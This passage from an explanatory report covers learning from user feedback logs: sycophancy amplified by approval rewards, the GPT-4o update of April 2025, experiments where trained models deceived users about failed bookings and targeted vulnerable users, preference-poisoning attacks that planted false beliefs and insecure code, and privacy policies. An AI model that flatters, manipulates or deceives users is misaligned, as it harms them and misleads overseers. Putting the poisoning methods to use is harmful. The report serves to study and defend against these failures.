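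The gains were smaller with real feedback. Training on WildChat users' messages with self-distillation on fixes raised Ministral's AlpacaEval score by only 0.45 points. The second set of weights added another 2.1 points by revising about 12% of the answers, but using it takes extra computation on every request.

The quality of the feedback may explain part of this difference. A judge model checked whether the user's first follow-up to each request was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. It found fully usable feedback for 97% of the requests with simulated users but only 50% of those with real ones. After matching the two sets by type of task, the figures were 97% and 54%. FACA's gains and the rapid personalisation that Kleine Buening and colleagues achieved may therefore be harder to reproduce with real users.

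## When training on approval produces flattery and manipulation

Most methods for learning from logs treat a user's approval as a sign of a good answer. But people sometimes approve of an answer and regret it later, or never find out that it harmed them. Training on immediate approval will favour such answers if they please people more than honest ones do. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

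### How a flattering answer wins

Suppose programmers ask an assistant whether their date parser is ready to process customer records. The parser mishandles leap years. An honest answer points out the fault, while a flattering one praises the code and recommends releasing it. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Outcome | Flattering answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| User gives a thumbs-up at once | 80% | 60% |
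| User is satisfied a month later | 50% | 75% |
| Customer records are correct | 20% | 90% |

Users' later satisfaction is a better measure of an answer's quality than a thumbs-up, but it still overrates flattering answers because some users never notice that their records are wrong.

Now suppose the developer uses the thumbs-up rate as the reward, and the reference model flatters 10% of the time. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{(0.8-0.6)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model:

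| Training | Flattering answers | Thumbs-up | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 62% | 83% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 45% | 69% | 58% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 86% | 77% | 30% |

A developer who looked only at the thumbs-up rate would see steady improvement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for this change. If $p$ is the share of flattering answers before training, the share afterwards changes by

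$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over flattering answers and $m_0$ is the same average over honest ones. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the change is 35 percentage points.

The formula implies that training has little flattery to amplify if the model almost never flatters to begin with. When $\beta$ is large, flattery increases if flattering answers receive higher rewards on average than honest ones. When $\beta$ is small, flattery can increase even if honest answers have the higher average, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can dominate $m_1$. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement with users' false beliefs, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

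### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

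The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But these A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they mostly measure approval again. In the date-parser example, such a test would have favoured the model that corrupted more records. Some expert testers felt the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because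 users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

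### What a model learned from repeated training on approval

The GPT-4o update combined approval with other rewards. To see what approval can teach on its own, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on simulated users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to a new set of simulated users.
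2. A language model playing the user rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations become good examples and the bottom sixteenth become bad ones, in imitation of occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
4. KTO trains the model once on these examples.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers chose four situations in which approval could be misleading:

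| Situation | Why approval misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | The user likes encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | The user can't see the error | To say the booking succeeded, discourage the user from booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
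| A user is unsure about trying something risky, such as gambling | Users who try it enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | The user likes agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of the conversations about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. Training a model to imitate only the highest-rated conversations, without KTO, produced similar behaviour more slowly and less reliably.

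In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. The model could read notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averaged over all users, harm would appear in only about 2% of conversations, and the users in those conversations would mostly be satisfied.

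In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model still learned to target them without the revealing notes. When both groups began with identical messages, it used their later replies to tell them apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. In another version, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than it had with people described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make a model more careful, so it takes longer to learn that harmful answers earn high ratings.

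They also tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first, adding ordinary safety data to each round of training, had little effect on the conversations about harmful habits, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might wrongly think the problem was solved.

Filtering out harmful examples with a judge model often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every environment. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. The judge often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors. In the political and harmful-habit conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful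 behaviour from borderline ones. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reused three of the four environments, concluded that whether safety training helps or hurts depends on the environment's design.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, for example, and risky choices always led to a good experience. Selecting the highest- and lowest-rated sixteenths also gives a clearer signal than real users' occasional clicks.

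### Whether real users reward flattery

The obvious objection is that no real person gave any of this feedback. The researchers reply that a small minority of vulnerable users would be enough to produce this behaviour, and that repeating the experiment on real people would be costly and raise ethical problems. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

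*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary users. The researchers used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B on preferences collected from 1,500 people in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to these and other models without knowing which was which. These participants rated the trained models about four to six points higher than the original on a 100-point scale.

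A judge model also scored the trained models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so real people do seem to reward flattery. But the added flattery would account for only about one point of the trained models' advantage, while more specific answers, a genuine improvement, would account for about two.

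Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four types of model in the same order as people did, but they were poor at predicting individual choices. They chose the real person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also favoured the first model in the list, choosing it in 45% of trials and the last in 7%.

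The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did, but they flattered the assistant far more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for real people. In real conversations, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other, whereas when simulated users flattered the assistant, its next answer tended to be less sycophantic. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that gradually escalates.

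These results support the assumption that approval favours flattery, but they do not show that users would give the more extreme feedback used in the manipulation experiment. GPT-4o was imitating ordinary participants, whereas Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward harmful answers. Their experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but nobody has measured how many real users would give it.

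### Whether sycophancy starts earlier in training

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The stages were pre-training on general text, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Each cell shows the sycophancy score after these stages, in that order:

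| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the large increases, and it used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

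Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each preferred its own answer to a wrong one. A user's suggestion changes the model's answer only if it shifts the model's preference by more than this amount. For example, if a model prefers the correct answer by 3 on a logarithmic scale, a suggestion that shifts its preference by 2 doesn't change its answer, but the same suggestion would if the model preferred the correct answer by only 1.

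After pre-training, models already gave weight to suggestions in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly increased the lead of the model's original answer over the alternatives, so models changed their answers less often even when a suggestion influenced them just as much.

The models' tendency to give in to objections developed mostly after pre-training. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

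Both studies are good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, at least in small open models. They don't show that training on users' approval is safe, because neither tested thumbs-up ratings or other feedback from a live product. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the training pairs were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three model families. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from those models. GPT-4o and the model in the manipulation experiment had both completed the usual training stages before further training made them worse.

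Supervised fine-tuning also poses a risk for developers who use logs. A model trained only to imitate the answers users praised can learn any flattery they contain, even without a reward for approval.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Delaying ratings until the outcome of an answer is known has the best direct support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the chat, and the other from ratings given after customers saw the simulated result of their purchase. For example, a customer told that a television had 8K resolution would learn whether it did before rating the assistant. Because the outcome depended on the product rather than the assistant's claims, the assistant gained nothing by raising false hopes.

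They then tested both assistants with 200 real people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two assistants, though one was much more useful. However, a shopping trip is unusually easy to simulate because each product either meets the customer's requirement or doesn't. It would be much harder to predict what happens to someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice. Developers could wait for real outcomes, but these arrive slowly, and many other events may have affected them.

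Another remedy is to limit the weight of approval and reward accuracy separately. In the date-parser example, suppose approval has a weight of $w$ and correct records have a weight of $1-w$. Flattery earns the higher reward only if

$$0.8w + 0.2(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1-w)$$

which requires $w$ to be above 0.78. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward had restrained sycophancy, and with Han and colleagues' finding that a smaller weight on hearts reduced reward hacking. But if the accuracy reward can't distinguish the two answers, flattery wins at any positive weight. This is likely for personal advice, where nobody can check the answer automatically.

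Rewarding a model for accuracy in one area may not reduce flattery in another. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during its last stage of training, even though that stage used rewards that a program could verify.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which lowers the reward for agreeing with a false belief just enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from the flattering answer's reward would do this. They prove that, of all the policies that avoid this increase, theirs stays closest to the one that ordinary training would produce. But developers must be able to recognise false beliefs, and because the correction only prevents an increase, a model that is already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning would remain so.

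Sycophancy tests before release seem worthwhile, since OpenAI had none when it approved the GPT-4o update. But general benchmarks are not enough. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Yao and colleagues show that tests which only count changed answers can also mislead, because a model that rarely changes its answer may still give the user's claim too much weight.

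Williams and colleagues recommend examining suspicious answers to requests like those used in training. Developers could also send the same request with different notes about the user and compare the answers. This would reveal targeting only if the notes varied in the detail the model had learned to use, which might be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

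## False feedback from hostile users and the privacy of logged conversations

Some users may approve of bad answers on purpose. Anyone with an account can rate an assistant's answers, and if the developer trains on those ratings, they can affect the model that everyone uses. The logs also contain whatever people typed, including names, passwords and medical histories, and training can store some of this in the model's weights.

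### How a few users could change a shared model

An attacker with an ordinary account can often prompt the assistant to write a particular falsehood at least some of the time. A thumbs-up then turns the falsehood into a positive example, even though the attacker can't write the assistant's answers or edit the training data. Training on that example makes the falsehood more probable, perhaps even for people who ask about the subject in good faith.

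Honest feedback can outweigh an attacker's only if honest users rate answers on the same subject. Suppose an attacker gives 100 thumbs-up to code that uses an unsafe date library, while other users rate 10,000 recipes, essays and letters. None of those 10,000 ratings trains the model to avoid the library. For the same reason, KTO's protection against wrong labels doesn't help.

Unpaired labels make the attack easier, since one approved answer is a complete training example. On a site like Chatbot Arena, which collects pairs, the attacker would have to wait until one of the two answers contained the falsehood and the other did not. If a judge model reads follow-up messages, the attacker may not need a rating button, because "Perfect, now add tests" could have the same effect as a thumbs-up. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their self-distillation method can't by itself distinguish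 hostile feedback from honest feedback.

Frequent updates could let small effects build up. If a falsehood appears in 1% of relevant answers and each update doubles its odds, it will appear in 56% after seven updates. Each update also makes the falsehood easier to produce and reward. A short training cycle leaves less time to investigate suspicious feedback, but it lets the developer replace a bad version sooner.

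### An attack with 200 false labels

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. They used KTO to train Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 labelled answers. Honest users were represented by 1,800 answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The other 200 represented an attacker who approved of particular falsehoods and rejected the correct answers.

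The researchers tried to plant three things: belief in an imaginary African animal called a wag, false financial news such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. They then tested the model on ordinary questions, without the attacker's prompts:

| What the attacker rewarded | Chose the attacker's option in a multiple-choice test | Effect on open-ended answers |
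|---|---|---|
| Belief in the wag | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure in 60% of answers |

The multiple-choice results overstate how far the false beliefs had spread. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the wag half the time, so 65% is closer to uncertainty than to firm belief. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about what a wag was, the model's answers reverted to its earlier knowledge. Even in a preliminary experiment where half of the 10,000 labels were false, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content.

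The result for code is more worrying because it appeared in the kind of answer people actually request. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it can already write is easier than overturning its knowledge. Insecure code also runs normally, so honest users have little reason to complain.

The number of false labels seemed to matter more than their share of the data. For the financial news, 100 false labels had a statistically significant effect. After the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. One determined person could supply 100 ratings. But a large assistant may collect millions, and the experiment doesn't show whether 100 false ones would still have an effect.

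DPO was also vulnerable, though apparently less so. The researchers call its results comparable to KTO's but report an effect of only 11% for DPO on the multiple-choice test about the wag, while KTO raised the rate by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with the argument that unpaired labels increase the risk, but one comparison between two sets of training runs isn't enough to establish it.

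The researchers simulated all the feedback and trained only small models. They confirmed that GPT-5, a much stronger model, produced a requested falsehood in 43% of attempts, but they couldn't train it or test any private safeguards around it. They trained each model on a single batch of feedback, so their results don't show whether the effect builds up over repeated updates.

In other experiments, attackers had more control over the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted harmful hidden behaviour in models trained with DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes results from the PoisonBench benchmark, where the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of poisoned data. Going from 1% to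 2% would add about as much harm as going from 2% to 4%, so removing most of the false feedback may leave much of its effect.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add new preference pairs may need a large number of them. An attacker who can choose which existing labels to flip may need far fewer, but ordinary users can't do this.

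### Which defences might work

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, so most are supported only by reasoning. The simplest is to limit how many labels each user can contribute. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 labels. This would stop a casual attacker but not someone who can easily create many accounts.

Limiting how many labels each user can contribute can conflict with privacy. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. A developer that does this has to count each user's labels before removing the IDs, because afterwards it can't tell whether 100 labels came from one person.

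Anomaly checks could look for a sudden cluster of praise for one claim, website or software library. Searching for repeated wording would be less useful, because the attack on Zephyr worked about as well when the researchers varied the prompts. Existing filters for preference data look for labels that seem unreliable, but according to *SAFER*, the attack that flipped 0.3% of labels got past conventional defences.

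General benchmarks are a poor way to detect poisoning before release. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed after the attacks, so a developer who checked only that score would have released the poisoned model. Automatic security scans of the code the model writes would be more likely to catch the insecure code. False claims are harder to find because the developer doesn't know which subject to check. One option is to compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that recently drew unusual amounts of praise, and investigate any changes.

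Developers can also change the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that resists deliberately flipped labels. It notes that earlier methods for fixed datasets mostly dealt with random errors rather than deliberate attacks. Protection against flipped pairs may not help against an attacker who adds new single labels, which is easier for a user to do.

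### How private text gets into a model

Training a model on a conversation makes it more likely to produce some of the conversation's text, which may be private. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a hospital, and the assistant's draft repeats the user's name, diagnosis and telephone number. If the developer trains the model to imitate the draft, the model becomes more likely to produce each of those details after the words that precede it.

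A model that guesses an eight-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of being right. If training raises the probability of each correct digit from 10% to 80%, the chance of producing the whole number after the right opening words rises to about one in six. One example would rarely have such a strong effect in real training, but the same details may appear in many of a user's conversations, and developers often train on the data more than once.

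Training on answers rewritten to satisfy complaints can also teach a model to reveal private details. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, then complains that it should mention a previous job at a named clinic. The rewritten letter includes the clinic, but the developer pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention it. The model then learns to supply a private detail that wasn't in the prompt.

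The attack on Zephyr is evidence that training on feedback can store specific statements in a model. In one version, the researchers placed the false claims directly in the training data as approved answers to plain questions. The model then chose the false option in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave the false information in 93% of open-ended answers. However, about 200 examples supported each planted idea, while a telephone number might appear only once, and the researchers didn't try to extract anyone's private data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model memorises a detail from a single conversation.

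### What filtering and differential privacy cost

Developers can remove private details before training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions steps to reduce the personal information in training data, and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Names and card numbers are fairly easy to recognise, but a description of someone's rare illness and small home town may identify them just as clearly without matching any pattern a filter looks for.

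Strict filters also remove useful material. A user who reports that a date parser fails may paste in the dates of birth that broke it. If the filter replaces them all with a placeholder, the model cannot learn which format caused the fault.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of logs that differ only in one user's data, and let $M$ be the training process, which includes some randomness. For any set of possible models $S$, training must satisfy

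$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including one person's conversations can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so nobody can learn much about that person from the finished model. Practical versions usually allow a small probability that the guarantee fails.

To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how far each user's data can move the model in one update, then add random noise. Suppose each user can move the model by at most 1 unit, and the noise typically has a size of 20. If 500 users report the same fault, their combined effect of up to 500 easily exceeds the noise. If only five users report it, their combined effect is at most 5, and the noise hides it. Differential privacy therefore makes it hardest for the model to learn from rare problems and unusual users. A larger batch helps only if it contains more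 people with the same problem.

The same limits reduce the effect of false feedback, since five attackers have no more influence than five honest users. But the guarantee weakens as more accounts act together. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 20 accounts could make an outcome up to $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely.

Before training on chats that draw on a user's other apps, Google may apply differential privacy or instead reduce the personal information in them, according to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*. Users therefore can't assume that the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy covers their data.

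### What the main providers do with chats

As of December 2026, the main providers can train on many consumer conversations unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic trains on chats if the user allows it, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that this setting is already on when people sign up. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* links training to the Keep Activity setting, and Microsoft lets consumer Copilot users opt out of training.

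| Assistant | How to refuse training | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Not used for training by default |
| Claude | Turn off the model improvement setting under Privacy | Up to 5 years in training systems if the user allows training; deleted chats usually go within 30 days | Not used for training by default |
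| Gemini | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Different terms may apply |
| Microsoft Copilot | Opt out in the privacy settings | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner | Separate enterprise data protection |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offer temporary or incognito chats, which the companies don't use to improve their models. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Grok and Meta AI among the other assistants that collect conversations to improve their answers.

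If a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When a user gives Google feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and it keeps feedback for up to three years if people have reviewed it. When a user gives Anthropic feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. A user who clicks thumbs-down because an answer mishandled a medical record may therefore give the company permission to keep that record.

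The exception also lets Anthropic train on a business customer's conversation if an employee rates an answer, although owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can disable the rating buttons.

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user opts out of training, their old chats remain part of models Anthropic has already trained and of training runs in progress. This matters more when updates are frequent, because a user who regrets sharing something has little time to delete it before it is used if the company trains a new version every few hours.

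Deletion periods have exceptions too. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them for breaking the rules. Since June 2026, it has also required 30 days of data storage for its most capable class of models on every platform, to support its safety work. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* discusses a court order that changed how long the company kept data but not which chats it could train on.

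Coding assistants often have separate rules. OpenAI's Codex has a setting for training on a user's wider coding environment, and the main ChatGPT switch doesn't control it. In April 2026, GitHub began training AI models on Copilot data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users who hadn't opted out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. The data include code snippets, file names and project structure.

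### Who is missing from the data

These policies exclude most business users and include most individuals who leave the settings alone. The resulting logs probably contain too much homework, hobby programming and personal advice, and too little work on company databases or hospital records. People who guard their privacy appear in the logs only when they rate an answer, which adds to the selection bias in their feedback.

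Suppose 60% of an assistant's coding requests come from businesses, and it succeeds on 50% of those and 70% of the rest. Its true success rate is 58%, but a log without business accounts shows 70%. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct this, because the log contains no business examples to reweight. The developer also never sees which business tasks fail.

Companies can fill part of the gap with data from their own staff. The Decoder reports that acceptance rates rose in GitHub's tests with data from Microsoft employees, and the Qwen Team and Tencent also trained on logs from their companies' programmers. But engineers at large technology companies may work very differently from staff at a small accountancy firm or a hospital. Developers could pay such organisations to share selected conversations, or ask them to test new versions privately and report only the results.

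Poisoning may also become easier when businesses withhold their conversations, because fewer honest ratings on specialised subjects remain to contradict an attacker's. The feedback that is left comes largely from consumer accounts, which an attacker can usually create more easily than company accounts.
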